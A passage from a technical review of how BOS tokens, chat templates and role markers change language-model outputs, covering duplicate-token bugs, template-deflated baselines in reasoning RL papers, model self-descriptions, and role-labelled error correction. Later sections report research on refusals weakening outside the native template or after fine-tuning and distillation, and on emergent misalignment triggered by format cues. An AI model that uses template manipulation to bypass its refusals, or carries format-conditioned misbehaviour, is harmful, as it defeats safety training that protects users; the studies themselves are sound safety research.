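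An error can also show up in a single reply. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) tested the first Gemma model on a knock-knock joke from Google's technical report, in which the right reply is "Gemma who?" The model gave this reply when the prompt began with a BOS token and had a line break after the marker that opens the model's turn. Without the BOS token, it replied "Knock knock." With the BOS token but no line break, it began "Sure, here is the complete response:". In a third variant, the word "model" came directly after the end-of-turn token, as in an apparent misprint in the report, and the model replied "Gemma what?"

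This test used one joke and one reply per format, so we can't tell from it how often the format changes an answer. It does show that a missing BOS token and a missing line break can cause different failures, and that neither necessarily produces gibberish. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning software Unsloth, also compared fine-tuning runs with and without the BOS token, and they list adding it as the most important precaution when fine-tuning Gemma.

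### What current software does

The Gemma 2 failure came from a rule tied to model names, which someone has to update for each new release. The same issue returned with Gemma 4 in April 2026. The serving engine llama.cpp runs models from converted files, and each file contains a setting for whether to add a BOS token. *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) makes the converter turn this setting on for Gemma 4, and a second change handles files that users had already converted. A log posted by ericxhc in *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp* shows llama.cpp overriding the file's setting to "true" as it loads the model. ericxhc posted the log because the model was repeating a placeholder token endlessly, but nothing in the log connects that failure to the BOS token.

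So two people can run the same Gemma 4 file through different versions of llama.cpp and send the network different sequences. The formatting paragraph in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers how generations end. Base models finish with an end-of-sequence token and post-trained models with an end-of-turn token, and anyone fine-tuning either kind has to add the matching one. To find out how the sequence starts, an experimenter has to check the token IDs.

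Evaluation harnesses have also changed how they handle the BOS token. In May 2024, EleutherAI, which maintains lm-evaluation-harness, had an open proposal to force the BOS token for Gemma models run through vLLM, according to its *Pull requests*. The harness can run the same model through several serving engines, and a rule written for one doesn't automatically cover the others. Version 0.4.9 then changed how the harness passes the BOS setting to the tokenizer, according to *Recent Releases of lm-eval*. A paper that names the harness but not its version and serving engine may therefore leave it unclear what the first token was.

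Smaller evaluation scripts have the same problem. One script for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct omitted the BOS token by default until Kaihui-intel added an option for it and warned that the old default could give incorrect results for models trained with the token.

### Which models start with a BOS token

A model's architecture doesn't reveal whether its tokenizer adds a BOS token. SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face, has the same basic design as Llama. In *Is there no BOS token?*, viktoroo encoded the word "test" with both tokenizers. Llama 3's returned 128000 (the BOS token) and 1985 (the word), while SmolLM2's returned only 2129 (the word). Two sizes of the same model can also differ. In May 2024, khaimai reported in *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default* that the tokenizer for Phi-3-mini added the token and the one for Phi-3-medium did not.

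A model can also have a BOS token that its tokenizer doesn't add. *Tokenizer not adding BOS*, by andreasgrv, describes a model trained for a study of web data. The model's configuration lists a BOS token with the ID 1, but its tokenizer returned an empty sequence for an empty text, even with special tokens switched on. The Pythia research models are another example, according to *In-Context Fixation* (2026), a study of how models copy labels from examples in the prompt. That study describes the behavior of each tokenizer it used and reports that no BOS tokens were inserted or removed by hand, so a reader can reconstruct the start of every input.

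| Model | Has a BOS token | Tokenizer adds it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.2 | yes | yes |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | yes | yes |
| Phi-3-mini (4k, May 2024) | yes | yes |
| Phi-3-medium (4k, May 2024) | yes | no |
| Pythia | yes | no |
| SmolLM2 135M | not established by the test above | no |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 | no | no |

The entries for Llama 2 and Mistral come from Kiya and colleagues, who could swap the BOS token only in models whose tokenizers add one. All the entries are defaults for plain text. A chat template may add a BOS token even if the tokenizer doesn't, and developers sometimes correct a tokenizer's settings after release.

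viktoroo also asked whether users should add the token to SmolLM2 by hand. A default alone can't answer that, because it may reflect the training format or a mistake in the published files. In Barbero and colleagues' boundary-only model, putting the boundary token first was harmless, with a loss of 2.69 against 2.70 without it. But that model had seen the token throughout training. The result doesn't carry over to a token that is in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the training text, since the network may have learned nothing useful for it.

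To use the same BOS token in every condition, an experimenter would have to substitute another special token for Qwen models. The inputs would then look alike, but Qwen's would begin with a token its developer didn't specify for that position. It is usually better to compare models using each one's own convention.

### How a prompt ends up with two

Both the chat template and the tokenizer can add a BOS token. The number in the rendered prompt depends on the combination.

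| | Tokenizer adds a BOS token | Tokenizer adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Template writes a BOS token | two | one |
| Template writes none, or there is no template | one | none |

irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, traced the route to two. The code first asks the template for text instead of token IDs. This text begins with the characters that spell the BOS token. The code then passes the text to the tokenizer with special tokens switched on. The tokenizer recognizes the characters and converts them to the BOS token's ID, then puts another copy in front, because its configuration tells it to start every input with one. With Llama 3.1, the prompt about the capital of France would begin 128000, 128000, 128006 instead of 128000, 128006.

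irvingjr adds that a common fine-tuning program also switches special tokens on. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model on inputs with two BOS tokens and later test it on inputs with one, or the reverse.

In its template guide, Hugging Face recommends letting the template function produce the token IDs directly or, if the code needs the text first, turning special tokens off when tokenizing that text later. This setting is right for chat prompts, but if the same code also sends plain text to a base model, neither the template nor the tokenizer adds the BOS token. A comparison of a base model with its chat version could then include the token only for the chat model.

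Duplicate removal in serving engines can also fail. llama.cpp has a step that removes a second BOS token. The step used to take its settings from the request, and when these disagreed with the template's settings, llama.cpp skipped the removal and sent both tokens. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* makes the step read the template's settings instead.

### What a second BOS token does

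Few measurements of the harm exist. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance but gives no figures. Peng and colleagues measured losses on short texts without a chat template, and the table converts those losses to perplexity.

| Model | No BOS token | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.7 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.3 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
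| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.7 |

Adding a second BOS token raised perplexity by 2 to 5 percent in all four models. Omitting BOS raised it more in all three Llama models.

The extra token also shifts every later token by one position, but this is unlikely to explain the damage. These models use rotary position encoding, in which attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, and the shift leaves the distances between later tokens unchanged. A more likely cause is that the extra copy can develop the same massive activations as the first token and draw some of the attention that the first token would otherwise receive.

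Losses alone can't show whether an average change of 2 percent leaves a benchmark score unchanged or flips the model's answers to questions on which two options were nearly tied.

### Why the error looks like a weak model

A missing BOS token raises no error, because any sequence of token IDs is valid input. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the harness picks the listed option with the highest probability, so even a badly disrupted model answers every question. Its accuracy falls toward chance, as a weak model's would.

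Milder damage is harder to spot. In Peng and colleagues' data, removing the BOS token from Llama 3.1 8B raises its loss from 2.66 to 2.79. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B has a loss of 2.97, so the 8B model loses about two fifths of its advantage. Someone who saw only a loss of 2.79 would have no reason to suspect the input.

People noticed the problems with Gemma 2 and shisa because they could compare Gemma's results with a second leaderboard and shisa's with a sibling model, but a new model has neither comparison available. A very low score also isn't enough to identify the cause. Lin found that some other zeros on the Nejumi leaderboard came from models answering in Japanese when the scorer expected English, and from a scorer that accepted only exact matches.

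### A quick check with ordinary text

An experimenter can find out what a model needs by measuring its loss on ordinary text with zero, one and two BOS tokens. Take a few dozen passages that start where a document starts, and make them about as long as the prompts in the experiment. Tokenize each passage once with special tokens switched off, which gives the tokens w₁ to wₙ. Then put k copies of the BOS token B in front, for k = 0, 1 and 2, and compute

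L_k = −[log p(w₂ | k copies of B, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | k copies of B, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1).

The sum starts at w₂ because all three conditions must score the same tokens, and without a BOS token the network has nothing to predict w₁ from. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) computed perplexity both ways for 20 models, but counted from the first token of the text with a BOS token and from the second without one. This can distort the comparison, because first tokens are hard to predict. Suppose a ten-token text has a loss of 8 on its first token and an average loss of 2.5 on the other nine. The average is 3.05 over all ten tokens and 2.5 without the first. The input with the BOS token would look much worse even if the BOS token had no effect on the rest of the text.

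Ready-made tools can interfere with this check. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *lm base class*, the harness computes the loss of a whole text conditioned on a BOS or end-of-sequence token, or on another prefix the user sets, so a run intended to have zero BOS tokens may contain one. As of ggerganov (2023), *llama : require first token to be BOS*, llama.cpp adds a BOS token to each chunk of text in its perplexity test, and its developers revised their published perplexities as a result. Building the three sequences of token IDs directly is safer.

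If L₀ is several units above L₁, the model depends on the token, like the small models that always had it first. Even a gap of about 0.1, as in the Llama models, can affect a comparison between models. If L₀ is no higher than L₁, as in Mistral, that is not a reason to drop the token from chat prompts, because post-training may have used it every time. If a model has no BOS token but a harness inserts a substitute, the experimenter can still run the check with that substitute in place of B.

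The losses show what input the model needs, but to find out what the benchmark software sent, the experimenter has to print the first few token IDs of a prompt from the actual run, skipping any padding the serving software added at the front. A correct Llama 3.1 chat prompt starts with 128000 (the BOS token), then 128006. If it starts with 128006, the BOS token is missing, and if 128000 appears twice, both the template and the tokenizer have added one.

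## Using, omitting or mismatching the chat template

A chat template adds far more to the input than a BOS token does, so there are more ways to get it wrong. An experimenter can send a question in the model's native template, with no template, or in a template written for another model. We expect a post-trained model to do best with its native template, because that is the format it was post-trained on. A base model has no native template in this sense, but researchers often use a chat template with it anyway, especially when measuring how much further training improves it. This choice can move a score from zero to almost 40 percent.

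### One base model, four formats

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba built for mathematics, on five sets of math problems. They sent the problems in four formats:

- The R1 template comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. It describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in ordinary text, asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, and ends by opening the reasoning tag.
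- The Qwen template uses Qwen's chat markers and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer.
- In the traditional format for base models, four worked examples come before the question.
- With no template, the model receives only the question.

The researchers always took the most likely next token and stopped each answer at 3,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

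| Format | Average | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Qwen template | 26.5 | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| No template | 38.2 | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 |

The published table has 0.2 for AIME without a template. This must mean 20 percent, or six of the 30 problems, because the five scores average 38.2 with 20.0 in that cell and 34.2 with 0.2.

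The weights are the same in every row. The formats rank in the same order for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with averages of 7.9, 19.7, 24.2 and 33.1. The formats differ in their instructions as well as their role markers, so the scores reflect the whole wrapper. The zeros in the table are also suspicious, because the model tested there solves 69 percent of MATH-500 without a template. With the R1 template, it may have given some correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize.

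Other studies have also found higher scores without the chat template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with and without the official template, using both the single most likely answer and the average of 16 sampled answers. Both models scored much lower with the template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B base model without a template because that clearly gave the best scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 math questions with the native chat template on and off, keeping the prompt's content the same, including one worked example. The template lowered accuracy in all six models.

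### Why the bare question can work best

A pure base model may extend a question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues tested whether a template helps by sending 500 math questions to six base models. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question, correctly or not. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question without a template, while Llama 3.1 8B and two DeepSeek models tried more often with the R1 template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of attempts. Because the test counts only attempts, it doesn't measure how much the R1 template improves the accuracy of the Llama or DeepSeek models.

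Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. Qwen's developers included question-answer pairs from chat data at that stage. If they joined each question q directly to its answer o and trained on the combined text, the model learned to raise

log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q).

The last term trains the model to answer right after a bare question. A template replaces q with T(q), an input this training didn't cover. On this account, the Qwen "base" model has already had something close to instruction tuning, in a format without a template.

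The researchers did not inspect Qwen's training data to confirm this. They gave Llama 3.2 3B extra pretraining on joined question-answer text, and reinforcement learning then worked much better. But they used the R1 template for the reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that such pretraining makes the bare question the best format.

Memorized test questions are another possible cause. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of them and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2 percent correctly. A model that has memorized a problem has probably seen it without chat markers, so adding them could make recall harder.

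But memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the same test on Minerva Math, the model completed only 0.37 percent of the questions exactly, yet Liu and colleagues found that its Minerva score rose from 9.9 to 21.3 percent without the Qwen template.

### How the baseline changes a training gain

These differences matter most when researchers claim that training has improved a model. Suppose reinforcement learning raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score to 40 percent. The gain is 40 points if the researchers tested the original model with the R1 template, 13.5 points if they used the Qwen template, and 1.8 points if they used no template.

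Let A(W, T) be the accuracy of weights W under template T. Write W₀ for the original weights, W₁ for the trained weights and N for no template. The gain under template T has two parts:

A(W₁, T) − A(W₀, T) = [A(W₁, T) − A(W₀, N)] + [A(W₀, N) − A(W₀, T)].

The first bracket is the improvement over the original model's best score. The second is the accuracy that the original model lost because of the template and that training recovered. The 40-point gain under the R1 template consists of 1.8 points of improvement and 38.2 points of recovery. Under the Qwen template, improvement is also 1.8 points, but recovery is 11.7.

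Someone who has to deploy the model with the Qwen template gets the full 13.5-point gain. There is much less support for the claim that training taught the model new mathematics, because the original weights could already reach 38.2 percent.

Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with the R1 template, the Qwen template and no template. Accuracy started at 7.9, 24.2 and 33.1 percent, respectively. With a suitable set of training questions, each run reached about 40 percent, a gain of roughly 32, 16 and 7 points. They describe the template as destroying the model's ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it. The template lowers accuracy before training has changed any weights, so the original model can still solve the problems if the experimenter removes the template.

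The template also affected which training questions worked. With the R1 template, the model's final score was lower when it trained on narrow question sets. With the Qwen template, it scored best after training on 8,000 grade-school problems, even though the benchmarks were much harder. Liu and colleagues infer that training has more to rebuild when the template is badly matched, so it needs a broad set of questions, while a better match lets easy questions reinforce reasoning the model already has. Researchers who use only one template could therefore mistake an effect of the template for a general fact about training data.

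Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 was adaptation to the template. Training raised the model's accuracy only to about what the original model scored without the template. However, on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized, training with correct rewards did improve it beyond the original model's limits, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

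Gains from reinforcement learning can also remain large when measured against a strong baseline. Hu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 16.8 percent on AIME 2024 without a template, which was its best format. Three models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning scored 27.3, 41.9 and 50.6 percent with their own templates, gains of about 10 to 34 points.

Using the same template before and after training makes for a fair comparison if the starting model already handles that template well. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) met this condition. It trained four sizes of a post-trained model to act as sellers and used each model's own template for both the original and the trained version. The generation prompt had 10 tokens in the two smaller models and 14 in the two larger ones. This difference could not affect the measured gain at any one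 size, but a comparison between sizes would still include it.

A model doesn't always do best in the format it was trained with. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), models trained with the DAPO math prompt format scored higher when tested with another format, TTRL. Across the study's three training settings, matching the test format to the training format gave no consistent advantage.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can become significantly worse if its deployed template differs from the format used in reinforcement learning by even a missing newline or trailing space. To prevent this, Laguna's developers render the conversation with the production template after every generation step during training and check that it exactly matches the stored text.

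### Seven papers with low baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, some of which reported large improvements from random rewards or no external reward. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the model developer's figures or with standardized evaluations. Most of the papers had reported a starting score that was much too low. In several, the trained model scored below the correct starting score.

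Besides the template, the audit lists other settings that can lower a baseline, and they act at different points in the experiment.

| Setting | What it changes | How it can lower the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Template or prompt format | the tokens before the answer | the model continues the text or answers badly |
| Worked examples | the content of the prompt | without them, the model doesn't follow the expected answer format |
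| Sampling temperature | how software picks each token | unlikely tokens derail the reasoning |
| Output limit | how long the answer can be | the answer stops before the result |
| Answer parsing | how the scorer finds the result | the scorer marks a correct answer wrong |

Reinforcement learning can compensate for several of these problems at once. A model that learns to write shorter answers and put the result in a box will score higher even if it reasons no better. Chandak and colleagues did not measure how much each setting contributed, and where a paper described its evaluation, they could only make an informed guess about what had gone wrong.

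*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 28.8 points from correct ones. In Liu and colleagues' table, the same model scores 18.4 points higher on MATH-500 when the Qwen template is removed, with no training. So a template effect could be large enough to account for most of the gain from random rewards, although this doesn't prove that it did.

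Answer format can lower a model's score even when the template is right. Hu and colleagues tested DAPO-32B, a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, with the prompt template from its original paper. It scored 68.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 70.1 percent for Qwen2.5-32B itself. They suggest this was because DAPO-32B's training had accepted only whole-number answers.

The audit compares published scores and does not rerun the original and trained models under the same settings. Better settings might have raised both models' scores, in which case some of the reported gains would remain. The audit therefore shows that these papers' evidence is weak, but not that their training methods had no effect.

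### How post-trained models describe themselves

The template also affects how models answer questions that have no correct answer. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families ten questions about themselves, such as what was happening computationally as they wrote. The models answered with and without their chat templates, and the matching base models received the same questions as plain text. The study sampled ten answers to each question, and a judge model recorded whether each answer disclaimed inner experience ("I'm just a language model") or claimed it ("I feel").

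| Model and input | Disclaims experience | Claims experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Post-trained model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

This design separates the effect of the weights from that of the template. With plain text, disclaimers of experience are 24 points more common from the post-trained weights than from the base weights, and adding the template raises the rate by another 17 points. Claims of experience are also more common in the post-trained models than in the base models, but the template almost eliminates them.

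Maczan also found a pattern in the hidden states of three models that was associated with disclaimers. Adding this pattern while the models ran without a template made them give disclaimers at least as often as they did with one. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 33 to 53 percent, compared with 52 percent with the template. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5 7B, because a random pattern of the same size also changed its disclaimer rate substantially. Still, the study gives researchers good reason to test models with and without the template before treating a model's statements about itself as evidence of what it is like.

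### Refusals and the template's own tokens

Aligned models often refuse harmful requests less reliably outside their native template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in many of these models depend heavily on the template tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the models they tested represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal mainly at the template's closing tokens.

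A low refusal rate without the template is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot recognize harmful requests. It is also poor evidence of how often the model refuses in a product that always applies the template.

### Fine-tuned skills under other templates

Developers often fine-tune a post-trained model for a particular task, and what it learns may depend on the template they use. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on grade-school math with several templates and tested each resulting model with every template. Some templates used the tags that Llama 2 puts around an instruction, and others used plain text. Two included the wording of Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuning project. The table gives math accuracy in percent for four of the templates.

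| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain text | Plain Alpaca wording | Llama tags | Alpaca wording in Llama tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Plain text | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Plain Alpaca wording | 6.1 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama tags | 25.1 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Alpaca wording in Llama tags | 7.5 | 32.5 | 15.6 | 33.1 |

Each fine-tuned model scored highest with the template from its own training, but some skills carried over well to other templates. For the model trained on plain Alpaca wording, the familiar wording mattered more than the role tags. It scored 32.2 percent when that wording appeared inside Llama tags and 21.3 percent with the tags alone, almost the same as before fine-tuning. With plain text, its score fell from 15.3 percent before fine-tuning to 6.1 percent after.

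### Refusals after fine-tuning and distillation

Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless math problems made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that this effect was usually largest when the training and test templates matched. When both templates used Llama tags, the share of harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 2.75 to 11 percent.

They recommend leaving the safety instruction out during fine-tuning and adding it when the model is in use. This gave a harmful response rate of 1.1 percent and math accuracy of 30.0 percent. Including the instruction both times gave 33.5 percent accuracy, but the harmful response rate was 18.1 percent. A developer who makes training and testing as similar as possible may therefore gain a little accuracy but lose much of the model's safety training.

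Distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher's output probabilities, has a similar problem. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three post-trained students on harmless instructions, formatted either as plain text or with each model family's native chat template. They then tested every student with the chat template. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, that each student complied with.

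| Student | Before distillation | After plain-text distillation | After chat-template distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Plain-text distillation didn't always preserve refusals. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, Llama's rate rose from 12.2 to 29.8 percent after plain-text distillation and to 39.8 percent after distillation with the chat template. Internal measurements were still consistent with the general pattern. The direction in the hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests changed little after plain-text distillation (cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99) and much more after chat-template distillation (0.53 to 0.75).

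Usefulness scores, which measure overlap with reference answers, also rose more for the students distilled with the chat template, by about 6 to 9 points compared with 1 to 5 for plain text. Using the template for half of the examples and plain text for the rest gave Gemma most of this benefit with less loss of safety. Its usefulness score was 29.6, compared with 30.2 when all examples used the template, and its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.9 percent instead of 51.4.

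Budathoki and colleagues tested the teacher's and student's templates separately. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate, where higher means fewer refusals, was 51.4 percent when both used the chat template, 18.3 percent when only the student did and 16.9 percent when only the teacher did. These results suggest that the combination caused the lost refusals, although they conclude that the student's template was the main cause. Students in the mismatched cases may also have kept their refusals simply because they learned less. No single type of template token explained the loss in all three model families.

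*The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how models learn factual statements, first tried fine-tuning post-trained models on plain text, without a chat template. This badly weakened their ability to follow instructions, so the researchers put each training sentence in a user message instead.

### Traits that a standard test can miss

If a fine-tuned trait depends on the training format, a test in another format may miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers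 added a system message asking for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data, the rate rose to 25 percent for GPT-4o and 43 percent for GPT-4.1.

The format of the training data also affects how strongly such a trait develops. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the amount of misalignment produced by training changed greatly when the prompts in three fine-tuning datasets were rewritten in other formats, such as requests for advice, without changing their content.

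The cues in both studies were ordinary text, so the results don't show that a model can tie a trait to special tokens. Budathoki and colleagues' plain-text students come closer to showing this. On SORRY-Bench, the students' refusals looked almost unchanged with the chat template, but testing without its control tokens revealed much of the loss. The original models also refused less without those tokens, but the distilled students' refusals weakened more.

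## Role markers and who the model thinks is speaking

Even with the model's native template, the experimenter still chooses a role for each piece of text. A claim can go in the user's message, a tool result, the system message or an earlier assistant reply. In Llama 3.1's format, relabeling a message from system to assistant changes one token ID, from 9125 to 78191, and none of the message text. Such small changes can affect whether a model points out an error, accepts a claim or approves a piece of code. It is harder to establish how much of the effect comes from the role marker itself.

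### How the roles come to differ

Because instruction tuning trains the model only to produce the assistant's replies, the model learns to respond to text under the user, system and tool markers, and to continue text under the assistant marker. Some developers also train the model to follow explicit priorities among these roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) ranks system instructions first, then the user's instructions, then text from tools.

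Information can affect a model differently in each role, even when it isn't an instruction. *Position is Power* (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user prompt. Negative sentiment in the models' descriptions generally varied more between groups when the information was in the system prompt.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how post-training changes a network's response to the assistant marker. They used the entropy of the next-token prediction,

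H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of vocabulary entry v. Entropy is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the next token. Llama 3.1 70B read answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some from other models, as assistant text, as user text and without a template. Its entropy was lowest in the assistant turn. In all three formats, it was lower on the model's own answers than on the others. The base model showed almost no difference between its own text and other text, and only a modest effect of format.

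G. and Lindsey followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through its post-training. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the model was more certain on its own text than on other models' text, but only in the assistant turn. After later training on preferences between answers, this difference also appeared in the user turn and in plain text. Reinforcement learning then widened it. Two post-trained versions of one base model may therefore depend on the role marker to different degrees.

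The model's hidden states also reflect the roles. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared a model's hidden states for the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue. Adding a direction derived from this comparison to the hidden states made the model write more like a user. However, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used internal probes and found that writing style can outweigh the role tag in the model's internal representation of who is speaking.

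### A wrong claim under five labels

Language models often miss errors in their own reasoning that they would catch in someone else's. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the role label explains this. They took a model's step-by-step solution and inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", as a new block of the model's own thought. The model then continued for two turns. They kept only the problems where it left the claim uncorrected, then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any intermediate result that looked wrong.

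They ran each problem in five conditions:

- In the audit-only condition, the prompt contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and the audit request.
- A user message repeated the claim.
- A user message repeated the claim after the word "Wait".
- A tool message presented the claim as the output of a calculator.
- A system message presented the claim between tags labeled "memory".

The original wrong thought stayed in the prompt in all five. Before each trial, the software compared hashes (short codes computed from a text) to confirm that the repeated claim was byte-identical to the original. It did not compare token IDs, which may still differ slightly because a tokenizer can encode the first word of a claim differently depending on what comes before it.

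Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The study covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table gives the percentage of replies that identified the claim as wrong for five of these combinations.

| Model and task | Audit only | User, with "Wait" | User | Calculator | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
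| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0.0 | 60.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 16.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, math | 40.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, math | 76.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one external label produced a statistically significant increase, and the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 points. The increase remained significant in nine settings after correction for the number of comparisons. A single problem changes the rate by 3.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

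The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. None of the labels significantly changed how often gpt-oss-20b named the error. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning switched on, rose from 53.3 to 83.3 percent with the memory label and barely changed with the others. DeepSeek-R1 named the error in all 57 of its trials, including those with only the audit request. A model that already names most errors has little room to improve, so these results don't show that it ignores role labels. Still, experimenters shouldn't expect current models that reason by default to show gains as large as Llama 3.3's.

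### Separating the label from the repetition

The audit-only prompt contains the wrong claim once, while the relabeled prompts contain it twice. The second copy could direct the model to the error, whatever its label. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a graded series of wrappers on Qwen2.5-72B's math problems, from bare brackets to the full memory message. They also tried other tags in the system message and a second copy inside the model's thought. The table lists these controls with the main conditions.

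| How the prompt repeats the claim | Replies that name the error |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Inside the model's thought | 23.3% |
| System message, nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Bare brackets | 33.3% |
| After the prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| XML tags without a role | 40.0% |
| User message | 43.3% |
| Calculator message | 43.3% |
| System message, "note" tag | 50.0% |
| System message, "context" or "reference" tag | 53.3% |
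| System message, "retrieved" tag | 63.3% |
| System message, "memory" tag | 70.0% |

With no second copy of the claim, the model named the error in five of the 30 problems. Repeating the claim in the model's thought raised this to seven, a difference that could be chance. Putting the copy in XML tags without a role raised it to 12, and putting it in the memory message raised it to 21. So seven of the 16 corrections gained with the memory message required no new role label.

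Chen and colleagues attribute the other nine, or 30 points, to the role tag. But the memory message differs from the plain XML tags in both its role and the name of its tag. A system message with a nonsense tag reached only 30.0 percent, less than XML tags without any role. User and calculator messages led to only one more correction than the role-free XML tags. On this model, the system role alone seems to add little, and the word "memory" accounts for much of the gain. Testing the "memory" tag outside the system role would show whether the word helps without that role.

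Llama 3.3 provides better evidence that labels matter. In all three external roles, its math prompts contained a second copy, yet it named the error in 3.3 percent of replies with the calculator label, 60.0 percent with the user label and 86.7 percent with the memory label. Repetition can't explain these differences, as long as the template rendered every message.

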